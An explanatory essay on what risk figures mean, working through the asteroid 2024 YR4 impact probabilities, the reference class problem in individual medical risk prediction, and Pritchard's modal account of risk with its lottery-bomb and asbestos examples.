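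The probability that the asteroid would hit the Moon instead rose from 0.8% in February 2025 to 4.3% in June, when the asteroid was too faint for any telescope on the ground to see. The James Webb Space Telescope observed it again on 18 and 26 February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) uses these observations to calculate that the asteroid will pass 22,900 ± 800 km from the Moon's centre.

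The asteroid stayed on the same orbit throughout. When NASA ruled out a Moon impact, it explained that the change came from better knowledge of the asteroid's future position "rather than a shift in its orbital path" (statement quoted in EarthSky's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 won’t hit the moon after all*, 2026).

### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

Suppose Earth is 1 unit wide, and the asteroid could cross Earth's path anywhere along a line 80 units long that includes Earth. If all the crossing points are equally likely, the probability of an impact is 1/80, or 1.25%. If new observations narrow the line to 32 units and Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 1/32, or 3.1%. If later observations narrow the line further and Earth is no longer on it, the probability falls to 0.

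StatsChat (2025), a statistics blog from New Zealand, pointed out on 19 February that the shrinking range of possible positions causes both the rise and the plunge. If the asteroid were going to hit Earth, the rise would look the same at first. The figure would then keep growing until it reached 100%, as ESA's *How asteroids go from threat to no sweat* (2022) explains.

If astronomers expect the probability to rise, it may seem that they should raise it straight away. But they should also expect that it may collapse. When the line is 80 units long and the next observations will narrow it to 32, the probability that Earth will still be on it is 32/80, or 40%. The average of the two possible results is

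0.4 × 1/32 + 0.6 × 0 = 1/80,

which is the probability they started with. If the observations narrow the line only from 80 units to 72, there is a 90% probability of a small rise and a 10% probability of a fall to zero. So when data arrive a little at a time, a typical history is a series of small rises followed by one large fall.

The real figure took several days to collapse because the range of possible positions has no sharp edges. It is more like a bell curve, with a likely middle and thin tails. De Wit and colleagues give the numbers we need to work this out for the Moon. Before the 2026 observations, the best estimate of one coordinate of the asteroid's path was −269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. It would hit the Moon if the coordinate was between −260,500 and −257,870 km, a strip 2,630 km wide and about 0.4 standard deviations from the middle of the curve. The standard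 bell curve has a height of about 0.364 there, so the probability was roughly

(2,630 / 23,000) × 0.364 ≈ 0.042,

or 4.2%, close to NASA's figure. The new observations changed the estimate to −280,610 km and the standard deviation to 720 km. The strip was now 28 standard deviations away.

### Was there a 3.1% risk in February 2025?

When the probability of an Earth impact fell sharply, NASA announced that it had "significantly lowered the risk", although nobody had done anything to the asteroid. Whether the announcement was true depends on whether the earlier figure of 3.1% measured something about the asteroid or about our knowledge of it.

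One answer is that there never was a 3.1% risk, because the asteroid was always going to miss. Richard Binzel, an astronomer who developed the scale that ranks asteroid threats, took roughly this view. Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Riskiest Asteroid Ever’ Is No Longer a Threat* (2025) reports him saying that in the end the probability is either zero or one, and any number in between is "just the space of your uncertainty".

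If "risk" means objective chance, he is right, or nearly so. The asteroid's path to 2032 depends almost entirely on gravity. The main other influence is a faint push from the heat that a sunlit asteroid gives off, and de Wit and colleagues calculate that allowing for it adds only about 5% to the uncertainty. A spacecraft might also have changed the asteroid's course, but nobody sent one. Some philosophers find chances in deterministic processes such as coin flips, but they rely on stable patterns over many flips, which a single asteroid doesn't provide.

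This answer can't explain how someone could have got the 3.1% wrong. Suppose a rival team had used NASA's observations and method but misplaced a decimal point and published 0.31%. If the only correct figure was zero, the error brought the team closer to the truth, and a fortune-teller who predicted a miss did better than both teams. Yet the rival team made a mistake, and a colleague could have found it by checking the calculation, without knowing whether the asteroid would hit. So the figure must have been right or wrong about something other than a chance.

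A second answer is that there was a 3.1% risk because the evidence at the time supported that figure. To see what this involves, we need to know how analysts get from telescope images to a probability. They look for the orbit X that makes this sum as small as possible:

S(X) = Σ wᵢ [yᵢ − f(tᵢ, X)]².

Here yᵢ is the position a telescope measured at time tᵢ, and f(tᵢ, X) is where the asteroid would have been at that time on orbit X. The weight wᵢ is 1/σᵢ², where σᵢ is the typical error of that measurement, so a measurement with a tenth of the error counts a hundred times as much. Many orbits close to the best one fit the observations almost as well. The analysts follow these orbits forward to 2032 and calculate what share hit Earth, giving more weight to those that fit better.

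Other people can repeat this calculation. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) describes a simulation that started from NASA's estimate of the asteroid's orbit and followed thousands of slightly different copies of the asteroid. Of these, 410 hit the Moon, which gave a probability of 4.1 ± 0.2%, in agreement with NASA's figure.

But this only checks the last part of the calculation, since the simulation took NASA's orbit and its uncertainty as given. The result also depends on how the observations are weighted, which takes judgment. On 18 February, NASA's figure was 3.1%, ESA's 2.8% and NEODyS's 2.3%. *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three groups compared their orbits and discussed at length how to weight the data. Their agreement is therefore slightly weaker evidence than it would be if they had not consulted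 each other.

Vavilov, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting*, disagree with all three. They grouped the observations of 2024 YR4 by the asteroid's brightness, estimated each group's errors from how far its measurements scattered around the calculated orbit, and re-weighted the observations accordingly. This reduced the impact probabilities roughly tenfold, and none was above 0.5%.

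The disagreement here is about how accurate certain measurements were, which is a question about the world. A sceptic about evidential probability therefore can't easily use it to repeat Ramsey's objection to Keynes, that when competent people disagree about what the same evidence supports, there may be no fact for them to find. Vavilov and colleagues tested their method on 15 other asteroids by calculating each orbit from a short run of observations and comparing it with the full record, which often covered many decades. The new weights did clearly better for seven of the asteroids and worse for two.

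Knowing that 2024 YR4 will miss Earth hardly helps to decide who was right. The probability of a miss was 96.9% on NASA's figure and at least 99.5% on theirs, so a miss favours them by a factor of only about 1.03. The asteroid's measured position is more informative. When the Webb telescope found it in 2026, it was half a standard deviation from where NASA's orbit had placed it. We would expect this if NASA's stated uncertainty was about right, or somewhat too large, though one such result proves little.

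The evidence therefore supported a figure of a few percent or less, depending on what it was reasonable to assume about the errors, rather than exactly 3.1%. That range is vague, but a team that published 30% would still have been wrong, whether or not the asteroid hit Earth.

A third answer is that all this is true, but the risk was 3.1% only for those who had the evidence. Something like this must be right, because people had different evidence even on the day of the peak. That evening Davide Farnocchia, who calculated the orbit at NASA, told the agency's planetary defence office that new measurements from a telescope in Arizona would lower the figure to 2.5%. A rival team with these measurements could have published 2.5% without miscalculating, while a team with only the older data would have had to explain how it reached that figure.

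But taken literally, the answer implies that a baby in a city where the asteroid might have landed was at no risk, because she had no evidence about asteroids. The probability is better described as relative to a body of evidence, whoever has it. A train has one speed relative to the platform and another relative to a passing car, but its speed relative to the platform is a fact for everyone, including people who aren't standing there. Similarly, it is still true today that the probability of an impact was about 3% relative to NASA's data and weights of 18 February 2025. Relative to that same evidence, the baby was at risk too.

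We can't ask what the probability was apart from any evidence, and it isn't obvious which evidence to count. *2024 YR4* (Deen and Lam, 2026) reports possible images of the asteroid in a sky survey from 2016. If confirmed, the images imply that it will pass 22,001 ± 49 km from the Moon's centre. So when NASA was publishing a 4.3% probability of a Moon impact, data that would have ruled one out may already have been in an archive. The 4.3% was reasonable given what astronomers had measured, but perhaps not if we also count the archived data.

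### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Engineers draw a related distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty, from the Latin word for a die, comes from randomness or natural variation in the thing they are studying. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek word for knowledge, comes from what they don't know. Better data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, the uncertainty about when a radioactive atom will decay is aleatory. The uncertainty about 2024 YR4 was epistemic, and two sessions with the Webb telescope reduced it by a factor of more than 30.

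The published risk figure depended on things that had no effect on the asteroid's path, which is one sign that the risk was epistemic. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) note in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* that a full moon prevented new observations between 9 and 15 February 2025. According to Borzych, the radar specialist Lance Benner thinks that if the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico had not collapsed in 2020, its observations would probably have led to the asteroid's removal from the risk list early on.

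De Wit and colleagues also imagine a second asteroid on the same orbit but only about 10 metres wide. It would have become too faint for ground-based telescopes in early February 2025, while its impact probability was still above 1%. Without a space telescope, astronomers could not have refined that figure. Both asteroids would miss Earth by the same distance, but we would have given them different probabilities for years.

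Still, the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty isn't as sharp as the names suggest. De Wit and colleagues say that a 10-metre asteroid hits Earth about once a decade on average. An engineer might treat these impacts as random events, calculate a probability of 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%, of at least one in the next ten years, and call her uncertainty aleatory. But the next asteroid to hit Earth is presumably already on its way, and once a telescope has found it, her uncertainty about it becomes epistemic.

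In *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (2009), the engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen accept this consequence. They suggest that uncertainty is epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if she doesn't. On this view, the label depends partly on the model and on what its maker can hope to find out. The label helps in deciding whether to collect more data, but calling an uncertainty "aleatory" doesn't prove that an objective chance lies behind it.

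### Why it was reasonable to prepare

The asteroid is about 60 metres across and could have devastated a city. The rock that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 was only about 20 metres across, but it damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured over 1,500 people.

Suppose, for illustration, that an impact would do $10 billion of damage and that preparing could prevent half of it. At a probability of 3.1%, preparations would be worth up to 0.031 × $5 billion = $155 million. At 0.5%, they would be worth up to $25 million. So it mattered in February 2025 which figure the evidence supported. Someone who accepts only the probabilities zero and one can say that preparing is worth either $5 billion or nothing, but not which, so they can't use this to decide what to do.

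This doesn't mean that space agencies should have started building a spacecraft. Further observations would most likely rule out an impact within weeks, and the most urgent task was to make them before the asteroid faded. The agencies have a joint group for planning missions against asteroids, which can start work when an object over 50 metres wide has more than a 1% probability of hitting Earth within 50 years. 2024 YR4 met these conditions, but on 5 February the group decided that it was too early to recommend a mission. It planned to reconsider around the end of April, when the observations would be ending. NASA had reasoned that waiting would lose little time.

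Waiting could have turned out badly, because the asteroid might have faded from view while its impact probability was still several percent. Astronomers did not expect to see it again until 2028, about four years before the possible impact. According to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026), planetary defence experts thought even eight years was too short to prepare a mission to push it off course.

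The magazine describes a similar problem with the Moon, where an impact might have thrown out enough debris to damage satellites around Earth. It was too late to deflect the asteroid, so researchers considered breaking it up with a spacecraft, destroying it with a nuclear device, or letting it hit. It was reasonable to work on these plans while the evidence gave the impact a probability of about 4%, and to drop them once the Webb telescope had found the asteroid again.

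## One patient, several risk figures: risk relative to a group

Astronomers could calculate the probability of an asteroid impact from the laws of motion. Doctors have nothing comparable for heart disease, so they rely mostly on what happened to other patients. Suppose a 55-year-old man asks his doctor how likely he is to develop heart disease in the next ten years. He doesn't smoke, but his father had a heart attack at 50. The doctor has records of 10,000 men who were 55 ten years ago:

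| Group | Men in the group | Men who developed heart disease | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men of 55 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Non-smokers | 8,000 | 640 | 8% |
| Men with a family history of heart disease | 1,250 | 200 | 16% |
| Non-smokers with a family history | 1,000 | 130 | 13% |

These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises with real records. The patient belongs to all four groups, and all four rates are correct. The choice of group can affect his treatment. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (Pate, Emsley and colleagues, 2019) reports that patients in England qualify for a cholesterol-lowering statin if their ten-year risk is 10% or more. Our patient qualifies as a man of 55, but not as a non-smoker. He qualifies again once the doctor takes his father's heart attack into account.

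A reference class is a group of similar cases whose frequency of some outcome we apply to a single case. The reference class problem is that every case belongs to many groups, and their frequencies differ. The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with consumption. Both statistics could be true, and we still wouldn't know whether to send John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, to Madeira.

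Better data would not necessarily help. In *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, Stern (2010) imagines six patients, three of whom will fall ill. A test could divide them into a high-risk group, in which two of three fall ill, and a low-risk group, in which one of three does. Nine different tests (3 × 3) could do this, because the high-risk group can contain any two of the three patients who will fall ill and any one of the three who won't. All nine are equally accurate, but each patient who will fall ill is high-risk on six of them and low-risk on the other three.

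### How far predictions for one patient can differ

Stern describes a similar case in intensive care, where Stanley Lemeshow and colleagues applied two models for predicting death to the same 11,320 patients. The models were about equally accurate overall, and their predictions differed by only one percentage point on average. Yet for about a fifth of the patients, they differed by more than 20 points. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, but only three were in both. In effect, each model compared a patient with a different group of people, so each figure could be correct for its group.

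Pate and colleagues used the records of 3.8 million English patients to study how adding risk factors to a model changes patients' estimated risks. They started with the factors in QRISK2, the calculator British doctors were using for heart disease and stroke, and added others in stages, including migraine, anxiety, the calendar year and the region where the patient lived. In the last model they also changed how they filled in missing measurements. Among women whose risk was 9–10% in the first model, 95% had a risk between 4.4% and 16.3% in the last. For men, the range was 4.6–15.8%. The usual measures of accuracy hardly changed.

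Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, compared 19 models on the records of 3.66 million patients from 391 English general practices. They fitted most of the models to three quarters of the records and tested them all on the rest. When comparing a patient who developed heart disease or a stroke with one who didn't, the models gave the first a higher risk about 87% of the time. But patients with a risk of about 10% on QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2, had risks of 2.9–9.2% on one machine-learning model and 2.4–7.2% on another. Of the 223,815 patients above 7.5% on QRISK3, 57.8% would fall below 7.5% on another model.

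Nearly all the models used the same risk factors, so this spread is not mainly a reference class problem. If enough people shared all of a patient's values for those factors, we could count how many of them fell ill, and at most one of the conflicting figures would be right. Part of the spread is due to a known mistake. Many of the machine-learning models treated patients who had left their practice as if they had stayed healthy, which made the predicted risks too low. We can't detect this mistake from the 87% figure, which depends only on how a model ranks patients, because halving everyone's risk would leave the ranking unchanged. Still, Li and colleagues report that the predictions varied just as much after they removed these patients.

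The most thorough newer study of how much risk estimates vary for a single patient is *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 59,400 models to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and applied them all to the same 100 women. When they changed only the random sample of 10,000 training patients, the middle 95% of the estimates for a woman covered 4 percentage points on average. When they also varied the type of model, the way of measuring tumours and the hospital that supplied the data, the average range was 39 points, and for one woman it was almost the whole scale from 0 to 100%.

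The experiment by Barreñada and colleagues shows that a doctor who sees one model's estimate has little idea of what another reasonable model would have given. It does not show that truly individual risks do not exist, which they say is so because of the reference class problem. All their models used the same six risk factors, and some of the models had no clinical value by the researchers' own measure. Each tumour was also already malignant or benign, like a die that has landed under a cup.

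Some of this variation can only be error. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) notes that retraining a model on the same data with the same settings can change a patient's predicted risk, even though retraining does not change the patient's actual risk of disease. Models do not always disagree this much. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines predictions of whether prisoners will reoffend, and finds that there can be many similarly accurate models without severe disagreement about individuals. But our 55-year-old would still have four risk figures even if every model were perfect.

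### A problem for every kind of probability

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every main interpretation of probability, not only the one that identifies probabilities with frequencies, either has this problem or avoids it only by giving us no guidance. On the classical interpretation, a probability is a proportion of equally possible cases, but we can divide up the cases in different ways. Two coin tosses have three possible results if we only count heads and four if we also record the order. If a probability is the support that evidence gives to a claim, the figure depends on whether the evidence is that the patient doesn't smoke or that his father had a heart attack. If it is a propensity of a set-up, we have to specify which features of the patient and his surroundings belong to the set-up.

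The philosopher Jonathan Fuller has proposed a subjectivist interpretation of probabilities for individual patients, which treats them as a doctor's credences. This seems to avoid the problem of choosing a group, because a credence is a single number that doesn't belong to any group. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this misses the real problem, which is to decide which objective considerations to rely on. A doctor who is 90% confident that our patient will fall ill has made no mistake if any consistent credence is acceptable. But if her credence should reflect the statistics, she still has to choose between 8%, 10%, 13% and 16%.

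Hájek's own solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional. There is one probability of heart disease given that someone is a 55-year-old man, and another given that he is a 55-year-old man who doesn't smoke, but there is no unconditional probability that he will develop it. On this view, the four figures don't contradict each other, but the doctor still has to decide which one to act on.

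### The narrowest group, or the patient's own body

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. For our patient this gives 13%, which seems right, since the other figures leave out something relevant that the doctor knows.

However, there may be no narrowest class. Suppose one study recorded smoking and another recorded family history, but no study recorded both. The doctor then has only the 8% and 16% figures, and neither group contains the other. John Smith's case is the same, since some Englishmen don't have consumption and some people with consumption aren't English.

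Narrower groups also give less reliable statistics. With 1,000 men in the group, the margin of error on the 13% is about two percentage points. If only 40 of them had cholesterol levels like our patient's, and five of the 40 fell ill, the rate would be 12.5% with a margin of about ten points. Reichenbach's rule doesn't specify how much reliability to give up for a closer match. If we keep narrowing the group, we end up with the patient alone, and his rate will be 0% or 100%.

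The search for relevant factors has no obvious end either. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* describes QR4, a successor to QRISK3 based on the records of almost ten million adults. QR4 adds seven risk factors for both sexes and two more for women. For women, this raised the measure of how well the calculator ranks patients only from 0.831 to 0.835.

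Reichenbach's rule is often sensible advice about what to believe, but it has an odd consequence as an account of what the patient's risk is. If a fire destroyed the records of family history, the narrowest class with good data would be the non-smokers, and his risk would fall from 13% to 8%. That makes sense if his risk is an evidential probability, but not if it is a fact about his heart.

Another reply is that his body has a chance of developing heart disease, and that the groups only provide evidence about it. *The surprising implications of familial association in disease risk* (2017) treats individual risk as a real quantity of this kind and infers how much it varies from how diseases cluster in families. Let P be a person's risk, and suppose that siblings share the same risk but otherwise fall ill independently. The probability that two siblings both fall ill is then the average of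 P², so the sibling of a patient has a risk of E[P²]/E[P], where E stands for an average over the population. Dividing this by the average risk gives the familial relative risk:

E[P²] / E[P]² = 1 + Var(P) / E[P]².

For Parkinson's disease, the average lifetime risk is about 1% and the familial relative risk is about 2.3. The variance of P must therefore be 1.3 times the square of its average, so its standard deviation is about 1.1 percentage points. By the usual measure of inequality, this risk is distributed more unequally than income in the United States.

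The calculation shows that some families have much higher rates of Parkinson's than others. It doesn't show that each person has a chance strictly between 0 and 1, because the same data could arise if everyone were certain from birth either to get the disease or to avoid it, and those certain to get it were more common in some families.

The patient's body also doesn't fully determine his risk. Pate and colleagues found that the rate of heart disease and stroke, with the other recorded factors held constant, fell by about 4% a year, or about a third over ten years (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). Some of this may reflect unrecorded bodily differences, but a man's risk also depends on his future diet and medical care, so any chance he has is relative to his surroundings.

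If the world is deterministic, the patient's chance is 0 or 1 given a complete description of him and his surroundings. Philosophers who defend chances in a deterministic world appeal to less detailed levels of description, so he may have one chance at the level of his cells and another at the level of his habits. We then have to choose a level instead of a group. Wroński (2020), in *Objective Consequentialism and the Plurality of Chances*, points out that this plurality of chances resembles the reference class problem.

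### From groups to individuals and back

Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, although the risk differs for each woman. Dawid traces the figure to a genetics company's website, which said that people with a mutation in either of two genes have a risk of *up to* 87%. He asks whether she and her doctors were entitled to treat a figure for a group as her own risk.

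A frequentist can take this step if everyone in the group is alike in all relevant respects, which is never true of patients. Someone who thinks of probabilities as credences only has to regard the members as exchangeable, meaning that her probability for any pattern of illness among them would stay the same if they swapped places. In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if such a person learns the long-run frequency in the group, she should adopt it as her credence for each member. A doctor who knows only her patients' ages can treat them as exchangeable until she learns which of them smoke.

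Even then there may be several frequencies to choose from. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. We could estimate his risk of failing from his results in other subjects, from other students' results in statistics, or from his own results if he took the exam many times. A reasonable judgment of exchangeability could justify each method, and the methods would usually give different answers.

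Dawid sees no reason to expect the frequency to settle at a fixed value as we add more information about a person, and little evidence that it does. He calls the value it would settle at the "deep" risk. Evidence for it would be hard to collect, because fewer people match the description as we add detail.

Dawid therefore works in the opposite direction, starting with a probability for each individual and testing these probabilities against what happens in groups. A doctor who gives every man of 55 a risk of 10% will be right on average but wrong about the non-smokers, of whom only 8% fall ill. If her records include smoking but not family history, she must give non-smokers 8% and smokers 18% to pass every test based on those records. If the records also include family history, our patient's figure is 13%. The 8% is an average of 13% for the 1,000 non-smokers with a family history and about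 7.3% for the 7,000 without.

In 1982 Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every test of this kind, their probabilities converge as the sequence of individuals grows. So frequencies in groups almost determine the probabilities for individuals.

But the theorem applies to an endless sequence, so a forecaster could change our patient's figure from 13% to 90% and still pass every test in the long run. There is also no general method for finding forecasts that are sure to pass, and the correct forecasts depend on the information used. This is why Dawid finds individual risk elusive, and he says in a footnote that objective individual risks do not exist. But he doesn't want to abandon the idea altogether. A parole board that wants to know how likely a prisoner is to commit a violent act can ask someone whose earlier forecasts have matched the actual rates.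 Using only a few simple facts about each prisoner may even be better, because forecasts based on very detailed information are harder to get right.

Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* that making many predictions at once reduces the reference class problem, although statistics can't solve it for one individual. Suppose two models use the same records, and one gives each of 10,000 patients a 5% risk of illness while the other gives each of them 10%. If about 1,000 later fall ill, the first model was wrong about this group, but we still won't know whether 10% was right for any one patient.

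### Harms that no study can detect

The number of people who fall ill doesn't depend on how we group them. Hansson's chemicals A, B and C each cause cancer in five of the 1,000 people exposed, although doctors can identify only A's victims.

Hansson counts the effect of B, a rise from ten leukaemia cases to fifteen, as clearly detectable, which seems optimistic for a group of 1,000 people. If the normal rate is 1%, chance alone will produce 15 or more cases about 8% of the time, and statisticians usually require less than 5% before accepting that there is an effect. For C, where the normal number of lung cancers is 100, chance will produce 105 or more about a third of the time.

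In a larger study of 100,000 people exposed to C, there would be about 500 extra cases on top of an expected 10,000. Random variation has a standard deviation of only about 95 cases, so chance would almost never produce such an increase. But epidemiologists would have to rule out other causes, such as slightly heavier smoking among the exposed people, which is very hard when the increase is only a twentieth of the usual rate. C would have caused about 500 cases of cancer even if they couldn't rule out those other causes.

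Hansson also asks whether it matters morally that we can identify the victims of A but not those of B. Societies spend far more to rescue a trapped miner than to prevent a death that would be known only from statistics. He finds this hard to justify, because the suffering seems to be the same.

### Is being exposed to a risk itself a harm?

Exposure to chemical A clearly harms the five people who get cancer. Whether it also harms the other 995 who were exposed matters in law, because courts often compensate only people who have been harmed. Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, examines three arguments that it does. They concern "pure" risks, which never lead to injury and which the person at risk doesn't know about. All three treat a harm as a setback to someone's interests.

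Claire Finkelstein argues that people have an interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so imposing one on them harms them. She needs risk to be objective, because this harm is supposed to occur whatever anyone believes. According to Rowe, she understands objective risk as a relative frequency, but then her argument faces the reference class problem. Suppose 5 in 1,000 exposed workers fall ill, but 20 in 1,000 of those with a certain gene do. It is unclear which rate measures the harm to a worker who has the gene and stays healthy. Her argument would work better if each worker had a chance of falling ill that didn't depend on the group he was counted in.

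Rowe has a different objection. He imagines a lottery machine with twenty balls that will fire a gun at Adam, who is unaware of it, if it draws number 13. There is no risk before the machine starts, and the outcome is settled once it has drawn a ball, so the risk could harm Adam only while the balls are tumbling. Suppose someone who knows all the causes at work correctly predicts that number 13 won't come up. A guardian of Adam's interests who knew this would pay nothing to remove the risk. Rowe concludes that the chance itself does nothing to Adam.

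This argument depends on such a prediction being possible. If a radioactive atom controlled the gun, then on the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics no one could predict from the causes whether it would fire. Rowe could still say that an atom that doesn't decay leaves Adam's life exactly as it was. Finkelstein would disagree, because she counts freedom from risk among his interests. They disagree about whether safety is good for Adam in itself or only because it keeps him from being shot.

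John Oberdiek bases his argument on autonomy, which requires a choice of safe options. If Beth lays a trap on a path, she deprives Adam of a safe path even if he never walks there. Oberdiek measures risk by the evidence a reasonable person would use. Rowe replies with a case where Beth points a revolver at Adam as he sits on a bench. She reasonably believes that it holds one bullet and five empty chambers, but the bullet is actually a blank. On her evidence the risk is one in six, yet sitting on the bench is no less safe than before. Rowe goes too far in saying that this risk exists only in Beth's mind, since what her evidence supports isn't simply up to her. But he seems right that evidence alone can't make a bench dangerous. The trap is different because it would injure anyone who stepped on it.

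Adriana Placani argues that imposing a risk can harm people by violating their dignity. Her account of risk draws on objective frequencies, but Rowe points out that Beth insults Adam's dignity just as much with a blank as with a bullet. The dignity argument depends on what Beth believes and intends, so it doesn't need an objective risk.

If Rowe is right, a company that knowingly exposes 1,000 workers to chemical A may wrong all of them, but it harms only five. With chemical B, a court that compensates only harm would have to identify which five of the fifteen leukaemia patients the chemical harmed. It could instead award each of the fifteen a third of the usual damages. The company would pay the right total, but five people would receive too little, and ten would receive money for an illness they would have had anyway.

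## Asbestos in a wall and a bomb set off by a lottery: risk without probability

Someone about to drill into a wall of a 1970s house in Western Australia might wonder whether it contains asbestos. If it does, drilling could release fibres that cause cancer, whether or not anyone has worked out how likely this is. The cases of the atom, the asteroid and the patient each involved at least one probability, and the difficulty was to say what it measured. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard has argued since 2015 that how great a risk is depends instead on how easily the unwanted event could happen, which is a fact about the world and can differ from how probable the event is.

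### Two bombs with the same odds

Pritchard's main example is a pair of imaginary bombs, which *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) slightly adapts. A scientist has hidden a bomb in a crowded area, and nobody can find it in time. In the first case, it will explode if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery. There are 13,983,816 ways to choose six numbers from 49, so the odds against an explosion are about fourteen million to one.

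In the second case, the bomb will explode only if three bizarre things happen. The weakest horse must win the Grand National by at least ten furlongs (about two kilometres), the worst football team left in the FA Cup must beat the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen must spontaneously speak a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the odds against all three happening are also fourteen million to one.

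If risk is probability, the two bombs are equally risky. Pritchard thinks the first is clearly riskier, because only a few coloured balls would have to fall differently for it to explode, while much more would have to change for the second to explode. He explains this with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The less a world differs from ours, the closer it is. On his modal account of risk, one event is riskier than another if it happens in a world closer to ours than any in which the other happens.

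An attractive consequence of the modal account is that people can be at risk even in a deterministic world. In 1945, cloud saved the people of Kokura from an atomic bomb. If the weather that morning was already determined, there may have been no chance of the bomb falling on them. On this account they were still at great risk, because a slightly clearer sky would have been enough for the bomb to be dropped.

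The modal account works only if closeness depends on how much must change to set off the event, not on how much the event would change. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk*, a 2023 draft, objects that the account makes any radical transformation of the world a low risk by definition, including an existential catastrophe caused by AI. But an exploding bomb also changes a great deal, and Pritchard counts only the change in the lottery balls needed to set it off. The objection does show that he needs a more specific rule for measuring closeness than "similarity".

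A third bomb raises another problem for the modal account. Ebert and colleagues imagine that it will explode if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 come up. The odds are about 1.1 billion to one, 80 times longer than for the first bomb. Yet six balls would still only have to fall in a certain way, so the modal account makes the two bombs equally risky. Atoms raise a similar problem. An atom of uranium-238 has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, so its chance of decaying in the next year is about 1 in 6.5 billion. Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, point out that a world in which it does decay is still extremely close to ours. If this atom controlled the gas valve in the locked room, the modal account would apparently put the woman at as much risk as if its half-life were one hour.

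### What people say about the bombs

Ebert and colleagues described Pritchard's two bombs to 105 people in the UK and told them that the odds were the same. Fifty-five said they would rather face the second bomb, 17 preferred the first, and 33 had no preference. But 61 judged the risk of an explosion to be equal, only 34 agreed with Pritchard that it was higher with the first bomb, and 10 thought it was higher with the second. Of the 55 who preferred the second bomb, 21 still judged the risks equal, which suggests that a preference is poor evidence of what someone thinks about risk.

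The preference may have causes that are compatible with the probabilistic account. A lottery draw is easier to imagine than a Polish-speaking Queen, and psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate the probability of things they can easily imagine. People also like to bet on subjects they know about, as football and racing fans could do with the second bomb. And some people prefer bets with less certain odds when they can only lose.

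A simpler explanation is that the stipulated odds are not believable. Ebert and colleagues asked a bookmaker for odds on Newport County, a small Welsh club, being drawn against Manchester City in the FA Cup and beating them by at least ten goals. The bookmaker offered 5,000 to 1. If the three triggers are independent and each has odds like these, the odds against the second bomb exploding are 125 billion to 1 (5,000³). That makes an explosion about 9,000 times less likely than with the first bomb, so anyone who has the real odds in mind will rightly think the second bomb safer.

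Martin Smith, one of the three authors, notes in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* (2026) that we could restore the match by imagining a larger lottery. But we would then be comparing two events with odds of 125 billion to one, and it is hard to trust anyone's intuitions about such numbers.

Smith also gives a more persuasive example. A man takes a revolver at random from an enormous pile in which only one chamber of one gun holds a bullet. He spins the cylinder, aims at a stranger's head and pulls the trigger. If the pile is big enough, he is no more likely to kill the stranger than people are to kill someone in everyday activities like driving, but we would think him reckless and allow bystanders to stop him by force. Smith finds it natural to explain this by saying that the risk is high, since the bullet could just as well be in that chamber as in any other. But the man,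 unlike a driver, has no good reason for what he does. He also insults the stranger, as he would if he wrongly believed that an empty gun was loaded and fired it at him. We can condemn him for both without concluding that the risk was high.

### The asbestos objection

Ebert and colleagues' main objection to the modal account concerns the wall:

1. On the modal account, the risk that the wall contains asbestos depends on how close the closest world is in which it does.
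2. No world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself.
3. So if the wall does contain asbestos, the risk that it does is as high as a risk can be.
4. So if the risk is low, the wall does not contain asbestos.
5. So nobody can judge that the risk is low without taking it that there is no asbestos in the wall.

The woman with the drill asked about the risk because she didn't know what was in the wall, but the modal account requires her to settle that first. Jurors have the same difficulty in judging the risk that a defendant is innocent. The objection also applies to the second bomb, which Pritchard can call a low risk only by assuming that the horse, the team and the Queen will behave as expected. It doesn't apply to every judgment of risk, since we can call the first bomb a high risk without any view on which numbers will come up.

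Pritchard replies that the objection confuses the actual risk with a reasonable judgment of it. If there is asbestos in the wall, the actual risk is maximal, but the woman may reasonably judge it low if her information suggests it is. She would be mistaken, as people can be about any objective fact. *Reverse-Engineering Risk* (O'Sullivan and Mace, 2024) quotes him as calling this "simply a consequence" of treating risk as an objective feature of the world.

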